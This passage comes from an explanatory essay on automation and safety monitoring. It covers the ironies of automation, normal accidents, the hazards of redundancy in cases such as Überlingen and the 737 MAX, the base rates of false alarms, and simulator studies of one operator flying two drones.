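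She offered several partial remedies. If shutting down is cheap and simple, the system should do it automatically. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its crew need to stay in practice, either by taking manual control briefly on each shift or by training in a simulator. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice on the job. That spending offsets some of the saving that made one operator attractive.

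As an example of these problems, O'Hara and Higgins cite the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Airspeed sensors failed, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. Investigators concluded that the crew had probably never understood that they had simply lost their airspeed readings. Two pilots were at the controls, so having a second person does not remove these problems.

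Bainbridge's argument is at least as strong an objection to a dedicated monitor as to an operator with an autopilot. She concluded that automation gives people a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", and Ben has never controlled the burner. If she is right, the worst design is one in which nobody directly controls the process. Her argument supports some forms of bundling, in which the operator keeps enough of the main task to stay skilled and informed, but it counts against those in which automation leaves one person to supervise ten drones and take over any that get into trouble.

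### Do the predictions hold in realistic simulators?

Later researchers turned these worries into testable predictions. According to the lumberjack model, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, more automation improves performance and reduces workload as long as it works. When it fails, operators who had more help do worse because they have lost track of what the system was doing. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues say that their earlier analysis of 18 studies supported the model, but they accept that those studies included little work with professionals in complex settings. Christopher Wickens also led the experiments on the Army's drone jobs.

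Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, looked at the four studies whose participants were not students. The model predicts that routine performance rises with the degree of automation. The rank correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, were about −0.8, 0, 0 and 1. Each study compared only a few conditions, and a rank correlation of 1 means that performance rose in the predicted order, whatever the size of the increase. Four studies with such different results are a poor basis for predicting how a real control room will perform.

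Jamieson and Skraaning had also spent years running experiments in realistic simulators of nuclear plants, and in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) they reanalysed four of those experiments. In one, from 2009, automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when systems failed. The researchers searched awareness scores, performance data, video and interviews for signs that operators had lost track of what the plant was doing. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which operators seemed to have kept track. After experts had studied the 17 cases, the researchers concluded that the expected fall in performance had not occurred.

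In another study, researchers tried to confirm how automated each of six realistic scenarios was by counting and timing what the controllers, safety interlocks and other devices did. They could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios by changing the formula. This is a problem for any theory that predicts performance from the level of automation, because designers need to know the level before they can apply the theory.

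The other two experiments varied the automation of operating procedures. In the first, automated procedures made routine work more efficient (p < 0.014) but had no detectable effect on handling failures, situation awareness or workload. Its participants worked alone, and one slide describes them as mostly engineers, another as licensed operators. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published the second in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with four degrees of computer support, including none. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the model predicts, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.05). The predicted effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

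Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computerised procedures kept working and ought to have helped the crew deal with the fault. The awareness test asked operators which readings mattered but not what those readings currently were, which they also needed to know. The study had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and did not measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings of how far they had fallen out of the loop did fit the model.

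The point about the valve seems decisive for Bainbridge's objection, which is about people who must take over from automation that has stopped working. The experiment gives some reason to think that reliable automation does not dull professionals as student experiments suggest, but it can't show how they would cope without the automation. It also provides little evidence about a lone operator, because the participants worked in crews, and a colleague may have noticed what one of them missed.

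David Kaber, an engineer whose defence of levels of automation had prompted Jamieson and Skraaning's first paper, wanted to improve the levels rather than drop them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he proposes that each level should come with a detailed account of people's performance, workload and awareness, both when the automation works and when it doesn't. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he also argued that levels are convenient and that designers have no better alternative. They answered that several airlines had tried fixed levels and given them up, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids in ways that cannot be ranked as levels.

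Kaber does not think better levels of automation would solve Bainbridge's problem. He describes a version of it in driving, where the car handles minor hazards but the driver must take over for serious ones at a moment's notice. The less people drive, the worse they get at handling serious hazards. If their skills fade faster than engineers can design cars to deal with those hazards, there will be a period when neither the driver nor the car can handle them.

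## The case that added safety layers create new hazards

An engineer worried about that gap between driver and car might add another safety device, such as a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road, a louder alarm or an emergency brake with its own radar. Any of these may help, but each is also one more thing that can break, mislead the driver or act at the wrong moment. Some researchers think designers routinely underestimate this risk. These researchers judge a safety device by its effect on the whole system, including the people in it, and can point to accidents in which the device made matters worse.

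### Complexity and tight coupling

The best-known version of the argument came out of the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The manufacturer blamed the operators, but the sociologist Charles Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, blamed the system. He called the event a "normal accident", meaning one that was bound to happen eventually at some plant, however careful the staff.

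Perrow's theory depends on two properties, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately see or understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly changes the others. When a system has both properties, its faults are hard to understand and operators have little time to work them out. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in some rival designs.

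The trouble became serious when a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Engineers had added an indicator for this valve to the control room after an earlier failure, but it showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, so it showed the valve as shut when it was open. Emergency pumps began to replace the lost water. The operators saw pressure rising in one vessel and cut the pumps back to about half because they feared that the vessel would fill completely, which could damage the plant. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly, and the operators did not know that they were uncovering the core.

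Safety equipment caused several of the operators' difficulties. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off. A backup system for cooling the reactor was so likely to leak that the supervisor vented radioactive gas instead of using it. After the accident, the manufacturer told operators at similar plants to keep the pumps running. According to Perrow, this advice proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the instructions were changed back to something closer to the old ones.

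In other cases the safety device started the accident. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Perrow's theory is easier to apply after an accident than before one because he gives no scale for complexity or coupling. A plant that runs for forty years without a meltdown might have a simple or loosely coupled design, or it might have been lucky. His account of Three Mile Island still shows that a designer who adds an indicator or a pump has to consider what people will do with it, as well as how often it will break.

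### What a backup does to everyone else

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this thinking to nuclear security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could reduce security, and gave three reasons that apply to almost any backup.

An added component can cause the others to fail. Sagan's example, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints, is an airliner whose engines sometimes fail so violently that they destroy the others. He assumes that 40% of engine failures are violent. If each engine also failed on one flight in ten, which is unrealistically often, an aircraft with one engine would be lost on 10% of flights. With two engines, the chance that at least one fails violently is $1 - 0.96^2$,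 or 7.8%, and the chance that both fail quietly is $0.06^2$, or 0.4%, so the total falls to about 8.2%. With three engines it rises to 11.5%, because the third engine raises the chance of a violent failure by more than it lowers the chance that all the engines fail quietly. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because a guard who is working for the attackers can defeat the others.

People also become less careful when they know someone else is checking. Mechanical parts do not have this problem because they are unaware of each other. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004), a reply to Sagan, gives the example of two pilots who each had to confirm the identity of two helicopters. The second pilot could not see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot then assumed the other had identified them correctly.

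Finally, people may use up the extra safety by taking more risk. Sagan explains the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 this way. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint of its booster rockets, with the second as a backup to the first. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the cold might stop the first ring from sealing. Four senior Thiokol managers had supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings. Other scholars attribute the decision to launch to schedule pressure or NASA's habits of accepting risk, so the backup may have been only part of the reason.

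A backup can also hide faults. If a car has two brake circuits and one fails, the car still stops, so the driver may not learn of the failure until the second one fails too. Ghaffarzadegan lists this among the costs of redundancy in *How a System Backfires* (2007). He also used a computer simulation of a guard force to test Sagan's ideas. In the simulation, infiltrators made security worse as the force grew. Slacking wasted effort and aggravated the harm from infiltrators, but extra risk-taking alone did not make adding guards counterproductive. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and can't establish how real guards behave.

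Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, made much the same complaint about Sagan's numbers. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection. Bunn instead had each extra guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, this change raises the best possible protection from about 84%, with two guards, to about 92%, with five, and protection never falls to zero. With a multiplier of 0.95, the best possible protection approaches 100%.

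Nobody had published data showing which of these curves was right. Bunn pointed out that extra guards could also make one another more effective. Guards who expect to lose may run away, while a larger force may stand and fight, and it has enough people to put two on any task that a traitor could exploit. He wanted to test which curve was right with mock attacks on real plants, although he accepted that guards who know they are being tested are less likely to slack.

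### When every part works

The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks both Perrow and his critics focus too much on things breaking. She told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed." The parts do what their designers specified, and the danger comes from how they interact.

The solvent tank illustrates how an added safety layer can create a hazard. Suppose a controller adjusts a gas valve to hold the tank at 80 degrees. A separate cut-off, with its own sensor and valve, shuts off the gas at 88 degrees and restores it at 75. A hot delivery of solvent trips the cut-off. When the tank cools below 80, the controller keeps opening its valve wider, with no effect because the cut-off is blocking the gas. At 75 degrees the cut-off restores the supply and the burner relights at full power. The cut-off trips again at 88, but the metal under the tank is already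 so hot that the solvent passes 90 and may catch fire.

An engineer who tested the controller, the cut-off and both valves one at a time would find nothing wrong. The designer can't maximise both independence and coordination. One remedy is to send the controller a signal when the cut-off has tripped, but that connects two systems the designers had deliberately kept apart, and a fault might now spread between them. Another is to make a person restart the burner by hand, which avoids the connection but adds to Ana's workload.

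### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Each aircraft also carried a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft by radio, warns the pilots and, if a collision seems likely, advises them to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that they advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.

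Only one controller was working because his colleague had gone to rest. Germany's air accident investigators found that managers had tolerated this arrangement on quiet nights for years (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). The controller noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet and to "expedite, I have crossing traffic" (quoted in AIN, *German collision was the first of the TCAS era*, 2008).

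Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that the device said to climb. Another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who had received no reply, repeated his instruction, and this time the crew acknowledged it. The Boeing's pilots had meanwhile begun to descend as TCAS advised, and it soon advised them to descend faster. Eight seconds before impact, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, but they were still descending. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet and all 71 people died.

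The two protections, the controller and TCAS, were separate in almost every way that engineers recommend. They used different sensors and equipment, and one depended on human judgment. Because of this separation, the controller's screen did not show what TCAS had advised, and TCAS had no information about his instructions. He instructed the Tupolev to descend, while TCAS instructed the Boeing to do the same.

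Either TCAS or the controller's instruction might have prevented the collision on its own. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the BFU's finding that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller's instruction came too late to guarantee the required distance, but the Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would probably have passed underneath.

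The Tupolev's crew had to choose between TCAS and the controller without a clear rule. The BFU found that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The TCAS pilot's guide described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, so a pilot could reasonably conclude that the controller had priority.

According to MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003 so that TCAS advice takes precedence over a controller's instruction. The BFU argued that crews must obey at once and tell the controller afterwards, because a discussion could use up the time they need to avoid the other aircraft. TCAS is also preferable for a technical reason, which is that its advice to one crew takes account of its advice to the other. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports one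 exception from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which is that avoiding the ground still comes before obeying TCAS.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A pilot can refuse TCAS advice, but Boeing gave more authority to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on its 737 MAX. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward than on older 737s, which made the nose rise too easily when it was already pointing steeply upwards. An aircraft in this condition may stall, or lose the lift that keeps it up, so MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing described MCAS as a way to make the aircraft handle properly, not as stall protection, but it existed to keep pilots out of a dangerous condition.

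The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. During development, Boeing raised the limit on each tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could act again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it. The flight manual did not explain MCAS to crews, and most of the planes had no working alert for when the two sensors disagreed.

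In October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots pulled it up more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moved the tail. In March 2019, after another false reading, an Ethiopian Airlines crew also switched off the motor, but could not turn the tail back by hand at high speed. They switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

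Neither aircraft was close to a stall when MCAS first acted. If MCAS had only sounded an alarm, the false reading would have been a nuisance and perhaps a serious distraction. Because MCAS could move the tail, the result was far worse, and the pilots had to counter it while working out what was happening. A checker that can act turns false alarms into false interventions, so it needs better evidence than an alarm does.

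Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare the readings from both sensors and do nothing if they differed substantially. It could act only once each time the nose rose too steeply, and its strength was limited so that the pilots could always overcome it with the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

### Why people stop listening to alarms

When a danger is rare, nearly all of a checker's alarms will be false, even if the checker is right 99% of the time. Suppose one case in 10,000 is hazardous, and the checker catches 99% of the hazardous cases and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. It will then raise about 100 false alarms for every real one.

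A million cases would include 100 hazards, and the checker would catch 99 of them. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms would be real, or about 1%. The same calculation as a formula is:

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098$$

An operator who handles 1,000 cases a day would get about ten false alarms every day and a real one about every ten days. At five minutes per alarm, investigating them would take about 50 minutes a day. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right about 99 times in 100. Dismissing alarms can be reasonable if investigating them would take time from work in which the operator would more often find something wrong.

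People who cannot ignore a checker may switch it off, which makes its 99% detection rate irrelevant. The operators at Three Mile Island switched off their alarms, and Uber disabled the automatic emergency braking on its self-driving test cars to avoid erratic braking.

Better detection barely improves the proportion of alarms that are real. A checker that caught every hazard but still flagged 1% of safe cases would be right in 0.99% of its alarms instead of 0.98%. It could flag only about one safe case in 10,000 for half its alarms to be real. Designers can get close to this by requiring a second checker of the same quality to agree before an alarm sounds. If the two checkers err independently, about 49% of the alarms will be real, but the pair will miss two hazards in every 100 instead of one. That may be worthwhile if operators would have ignored the single checker.

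If the hazard were more common, with one case in 100 dangerous, half of the original checker's alarms would be real. The same device might therefore be useful in one factory and give almost nothing but false alarms in another, so a designer needs to know how often the danger occurs before deciding how sensitive to make the alarm.

### The reply from supporters of separation

Supporters of separate safety functions can accept most of this evidence and still want a checker. They would say that Überlingen shows the need to decide in advance whose instructions take priority, that MCAS shows the need to limit a checker's authority, and that engineers should test for unnecessary interventions as seriously as for missed dangers.

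The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which rescued the unconscious student pilot over Arizona, is their best example. Its designers had three requirements, in strict order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions with the ground. Collision avoidance came last because fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting these maneuvers.

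The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It waits until almost the last moment when a recovery would still work, by which time an attentive pilot would normally have pulled up. It then recovers the aircraft and gives control back. The pilot can override it. Test pilots flew low over rough ground to see whether it would interrupt them unnecessarily.

The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014. According to published counts, it had saved more than ten pilots by the early 2020s. These counts are stronger evidence than the Arizona rescue alone that an automatic safety layer with the authority to intervene can prevent deaths, but they leave out unnecessary interventions and failures to act.

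It also had an unusually easy job in some respects. The ground does not move, the map is usually accurate, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Other checkers deal with hazards that are harder to recognise or have no response that is safe in every case. An automatic brake that prevents a collision with the car in front can cause one with the truck behind. A checker with the authority to do only one thing is also no help when something else is needed.

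A more basic limit of priority rules is that they work only for foreseen conflicts, while Perrow's argument is about unforeseen ones. Two safety layers form one pair that might conflict, five layers form ten pairs, and ten layers form 45. Aviation had used TCAS for years before the Überlingen collision without settling whether pilots should follow it or the controller when the two conflicted.

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, redundancy. They call redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe. Engineers can often remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling between its parts instead. Air traffic control does this by dividing the sky into sectors and leaving enough space between aircraft that controllers usually have time to correct a mistake.

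Some protective layers are also simple enough that they hardly interact. In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson praises the devices that prevent nuclear bombs from detonating by accident. They rely on simple mechanical parts and three principles. Roughly, a barrier keeps electrical energy away from the detonators (isolation), only a signal unlike anything an accident could produce will open it (incompatibility), and in a fire a vital part stops working before the barrier fails (inoperability). Bombs have fallen from crashing aircraft without a nuclear explosion.

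For the solvent factory, the cheapest improvement might be to switch to a water-based cleaner that does not burn. Nobody would then need to watch the gauge for fire, and the factory would no longer need Ben, his thermometer or the cut-off. The Air Force cannot avoid low flying, because its pilots have to practise it, so it still needs something to stop them hitting the ground.

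## Can one person do both? Results from simulator experiments

When engineers cannot remove a danger, someone or something has to watch for it, and it is usually cheapest to give that task to the person already doing the main job. Researchers can test whether that person can handle both. The Army funded two such tests through a contract while it was planning to merge its two drone jobs. In 2002, Wickens and Dixon had pilots do both jobs with one simulated aircraft. In 2003, Wickens and colleagues repeated the test with one aircraft and with two.

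### Flying one drone, then two

The pilots in the 2003 study were 36 students on the University of Illinois aviation programme, all with at least a private pilot's licence. (The abstract says 24, but the methods section and the statistics fit 36.) They earned $8 an hour, and in each group of six the best performer won $10 and the runner-up $5. Each pilot flew one mission with a single aircraft and another with two at once.

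A mission had ten legs of five to eight minutes. At the start of each leg, a message gave the pilot coordinates to fly to and a question to answer on arrival, such as how many tanks stood near a building. On the way, the pilot searched the camera picture for a camouflaged bunker so faint that people generally had to look straight at it to see it. A pilot who found one put the aircraft into an automatic circuit, zoomed in and reported which weapons were nearby and on which side.

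Meanwhile, four gauges showed the state of the aircraft's systems. Occasionally one drifted into the red, and the pilot had about 30 seconds to press a button before the gauge reset itself. The pilot then had to identify the gauge and type in the aircraft's position. Flying and searching were the main task, and watching the gauges was the safety function.

The camera picture, map, messages and gauges were in separate windows, too far apart for a pilot to read two at once. The second aircraft had its own screen, joystick and keypad, so the pilot usually had to turn their head to check it.

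Twelve pilots flew by hand and read everything from the screen. Another twelve flew by hand but heard their instructions, and an alarm sounded when a gauge went into the red. The remaining twelve read their instructions and gauges but typed in the coordinates and let an autopilot fly there.

### What the pilots missed

| Aircraft and help | Bunkers found | Failures noticed | Average time to notice a failure |
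|---|---|---|---|
| One, by hand | 57% | 85% | 7.2 seconds |
| Two, by hand | 40% | 73% | 10.9 seconds |
| One, with sound alerts | 45% | 92% | 3.6 seconds |
| Two, with sound alerts | 28% | 98% | 3.9 seconds |
| One, with autopilot | 92% | 93% | 8.3 seconds |
| Two, with autopilot | 79% | 83% | 11.2 seconds |

When pilots were given a second aircraft, they kept up the parts of the job that a commander would notice first. Those flying by hand strayed no further off course, and all three groups answered the questions about buildings about as accurately as they had with one aircraft. But pilots found fewer bunkers in every condition, and the drop was statistically significant.

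The evidence on failures is less clear. Pilots flying by hand missed 15% of failures with one aircraft and 27% with two, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that a second aircraft does no harm, because with 12 pilots and at most one failure per leg, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Pilots using the autopilot missed 7% with one aircraft and 17% with two, and that difference was significant. Both groups also took about three or four seconds longer to notice a failure with two aircraft, and those delays were significant too.

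Adding the second aircraft slowed safety monitoring. It also harmed the search for bunkers, which was part of the main task. The researchers had told the pilots to treat all the tasks as equally important, but the pilots prioritized their course and their reports over both safety monitoring and the bunker search.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) describe a similar order of priorities in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a review of experiments on supervising several unmanned vehicles. Keeping the aircraft in stable flight comes first because nothing else can succeed without it. Navigation comes next, then the mission. The operator also checks the aircraft's health alongside all three, but this becomes "a distant, secondary task" when the operator is busy with something else.

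### How much attention did the autopilot free?

With one aircraft, the autopilot raised the proportion of bunkers found from 57% to 92%. Part of this gain came from the placement of the bunkers along the straight line between destinations. The autopilot followed that line exactly, but pilots flying by hand strayed from it, and 27% of the bunkers never appeared on their screens. Real targets would not line up so closely with the autopilot's route.

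Of the bunkers that did appear, pilots with one aircraft found 76% when flying by hand and 92% with the autopilot. This gap is 16 percentage points, compared with 35 in the table, so more than half of the apparent benefit came from flying straighter. The 16-point gap was only marginally significant. With two aircraft, pilots found 52% by hand and 79% with the autopilot, a clearly significant difference. In the 2002 study, which used one aircraft, pilots found 66% of visible bunkers by hand and 90% with the autopilot, also a significant difference. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the autopilot freed some attention.

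Less of that attention seems to have gone to the gauges. The 2003 study reports that the autopilot improved failure detection, but its own test showed no significant improvement over flying by hand (p = 0.26), and pilots did not notice failures any sooner. In the 2002 study, pilots with the autopilot noticed more failures during routine flight but did not deal with them any faster.

This complicates the case for keeping one operator and reducing the workload. An autopilot can free attention, but the operator decides where to direct it, and these pilots were searching a difficult picture. A designer who wants better safety monitoring may need to support that monitoring directly.

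### Three theories of interference

Psychologists have three main theories of why people do worse when they combine tasks. According to single-channel theory, a person can work on only one task at a time, so the others wait. If inspecting a bunker takes 20 seconds and dealing with a failure takes 10, doing both takes at least 30.

In single-resource theory, people can do several things at once, but all of them draw on one limited supply of mental effort, so performance falls when the combined demand is too high. In multiple-resource theory, there are several supplies, including separate ones for seeing and hearing, and tasks interfere more when they need the same one. For example, a driver can listen to the news much more easily than read it, because driving also requires seeing.

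To test single-resource theory, Wickens and colleagues scored the perception, thinking and action that each task required, from 0 to 2, and averaged the three scores. Flying came to 1.0, searching for bunkers to 0.7 and monitoring the gauges to 0.3. A pilot in ordinary flight does all three, so the total demand is:

$$1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.0$$

Inspecting a bunker scores 2.0 and reporting a failure scores 1.3. The aircraft circles by itself during an inspection, so flying adds nothing, but a pilot who has to report a failure while inspecting a bunker still faces a demand of:

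$$2.0 + 1.3 = 3.3$$

With the autopilot, flying requires only an occasional look at the map. The score for flying falls to about 0.2, and the total for ordinary flight to about 1.2.

These numbers show how a planner who considers only routine conditions could underestimate the workload a safety function adds. In ordinary flight, watching the gauges accounts for only 15% of the demand, but the demand is more than four times as high when a gauge goes into the red and the pilot has to report it. If this happens during an inspection, the pilot is already fully occupied.

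The scores were the researchers' own judgements, but they predicted performance in the search for bunkers well. Across the six combinations of aircraft and help, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was only 0.49 for the proportion of failures noticed and 0.18 for the time taken to notice them. Six points are too few for the exact values to be reliable, but an obvious explanation for the weaker predictions on failures is that the theory doesn't distinguish between warnings a pilot sees and warnings a pilot hears.

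The strict version of single-channel theory did not fit the results either. If pilots had to finish with one aircraft before starting on the other, they would have taken a second longer to respond to an event that came a second sooner after the first. The researchers found no such pattern. They think pilots looked back and forth between the screens, perhaps every three seconds on average.

Because of this switching, pilots flying by hand who had something to do on both screens generally took longer than if they had done one job after the other. Finishing the first job before looking up might have saved time, but it would be risky for a safety function, because nobody would be watching the other aircraft during a long inspection.

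### Why an alarm helped with failures but not bunkers

Pilots with sound alerts noticed nearly every failure, in less than four seconds on average, and did about as well with two aircraft as with one. Multiple-resource theory easily explains this. These pilots could hear an alarm while looking at the camera picture, whereas the others had to look away from it to check the gauges.

Pilots with the alarm no longer needed to check the gauges, yet they found somewhat fewer bunkers than pilots without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but IMPRINT, the Army's workload model, had predicted that the alarm would help pilots find more. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the glances at the gauges had been too short to interfere much with the search, like a driver's glances at the speedometer. They also point out that pilots were free to use any spare attention as they liked, which IMPRINT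 cannot predict. Either way, the pilots still had to divide their gaze between the map and the camera.

The alarm therefore mostly helped the safety function, and the autopilot mostly helped the main task. A designer would probably want to install both, but no pilot in either experiment flew with both.

The 2002 study gives a reason not to rely on the alarm alone. Its 18 student pilots each flew one aircraft in all three conditions, with no prizes. The alarm helped them notice more failures and deal with them faster during routine flight, but it made no detectable difference while they were inspecting a target. Inspection required them to steer the camera, zoom and work out compass directions, and they either failed to take in the sound or chose not to act on it. Wickens and Dixon interpreted this as cognitive tunneling.

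Across all three conditions, pilots took about seven seconds longer to deal with a failure that occurred during a bunker inspection than one that occurred during ordinary flight. The delay was about ten seconds when they were inspecting the building at the end of a leg. Failures also made pilots miss more bunkers. Pilots flying by hand normally found about 50% of bunkers, but only 17% of those that appeared just after a system failure. With the alarm, they dealt with the failure sooner and could return to the camera, and this drop largely disappeared.

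In the 2003 experiment, pilots with alarms noticed almost every failure, even during an inspection. The researchers attribute this to the prize money, because they think pilots focus too narrowly on one task partly by choice and will keep listening for alarms if they can earn a reward for doing well. If so, the result strengthens the case for a single operator, since a bonus costs much less than a second salary.

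But the two studies used different pilots, and neither compared people with and without prizes. The 2003 study also had too few failures of each kind for a statistical test. Even if the explanation is right, the kind of reward matters. The prizes went to the best performers in a simulation where noticing failures was part of the job. Ana's bonus in the solvent factory rewards only finished batches, so it might narrow her attention even more.

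### When the automation misses something

The autopilot in the drone experiments worked essentially perfectly. Operators of real systems also have to notice when automation goes wrong. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the standard experiments on this. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

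For some participants, the routine detected a constant proportion of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the proportion alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching malfunctions it missed. The researchers concluded that constant reliability had made them complacent. Perhaps changes in a routine's performance give people a reason to keep checking it.

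When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. Participants who also had to steer and manage fuel became complacent, which suggests that complacency is partly a way of rationing attention. People with three tasks tend to neglect the one that a machine already seems to be doing.

The result favours giving the monitoring to someone with no other task, but the sessions lasted only half an hour. A dedicated monitor works much longer shifts, with more time for the vigilance decrement to take effect. The participants also knew they were in an experiment and probably expected something to go wrong.

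A designer can also reduce complacency without hiring anyone by having the operator take over the monitoring from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in an engine-monitoring experiment, reported in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. The handovers helped both when they followed a model set in advance and when they depended on the operator's performance.

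Approving a machine's plans raises the same difficulty as watching its gauges. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap and others in which one operator supervised four, six or eight armed drones. The software proposed targets and routes, and the operator could accept or reject each plan or suggest another. Because the plans were usually right, operators began accepting them automatically, and they destroyed more non-targets under higher levels of automation. They had full authority to stop the software, but this was of little use once they no longer examined its plans.

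### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

The experiments that Cummings and colleagues reviewed produced quite different estimates of how many vehicles one operator can control. In one, operators could control up to 12 Tomahawk cruise missiles, which flew and navigated themselves and needed only high-level instructions. In another, the estimate was five armed drones for a mission against enemy air defences. Those operators performed well with any decision aid when their workload was light, but their performance fell when it was heavy.

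Cummings and colleagues caution that such numbers are hard to compare because "control" means different things in different experiments. Someone who occasionally redirects a missile has a very different job from someone who steers a drone and searches its pictures. A high number is also weak evidence of safety unless the researchers measured how many dangerous events the operator missed.

In another study in the review, people supervising up to four drones did better when the automation needed their approval before acting than when it would act unless they objected in time. Requiring approval keeps the operator involved, but it adds a decision for every action, so it may overload someone supervising many vehicles.

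### The missing two-person crew

Neither drone experiment included a crew of two. The results therefore show how extra work reduces a lone operator's performance, but not how much of that loss a second operator would prevent. This is a serious gap, because the Army already had two people on each aircraft and was deciding whether to keep them.

The autopilot and the alarm give a rough idea of what a second person might contribute. The autopilot did the job of a colleague who steers without error, and with it, pilots with one aircraft found 92% of the visible bunkers instead of 76%. The alarm did the job of a colleague who watches the gauges constantly. With two aircraft, it was associated with a rise in the share of failures noticed, from 73% to 98%.

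Human colleagues would probably bring smaller gains on these measures, because they make mistakes and have to talk to each other, for example when the payload operator wants the vehicle to turn while the vehicle operator is dealing with a fault. But a colleague could also diagnose an unfamiliar failure or take over the camera for a minute, and the experiments did not measure the value of such help.

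Wickens and Dixon had some reason to hope that a smaller crew could work. In the 1980s, Boeing convinced the FAA that suitable automation would let two pilots fly large airliners instead of three without increasing their workload, although that still left two people in the cockpit.

Wickens and colleagues gave "only a very qualified 'yes'" to the question of whether one person could control two drones. They expected substantial problems with less reliable automation. The flying was also easy, with no turbulence and a fixed speed and height. However, the participants were students who had practised for about ten minutes, and trained Army operators might have done better.

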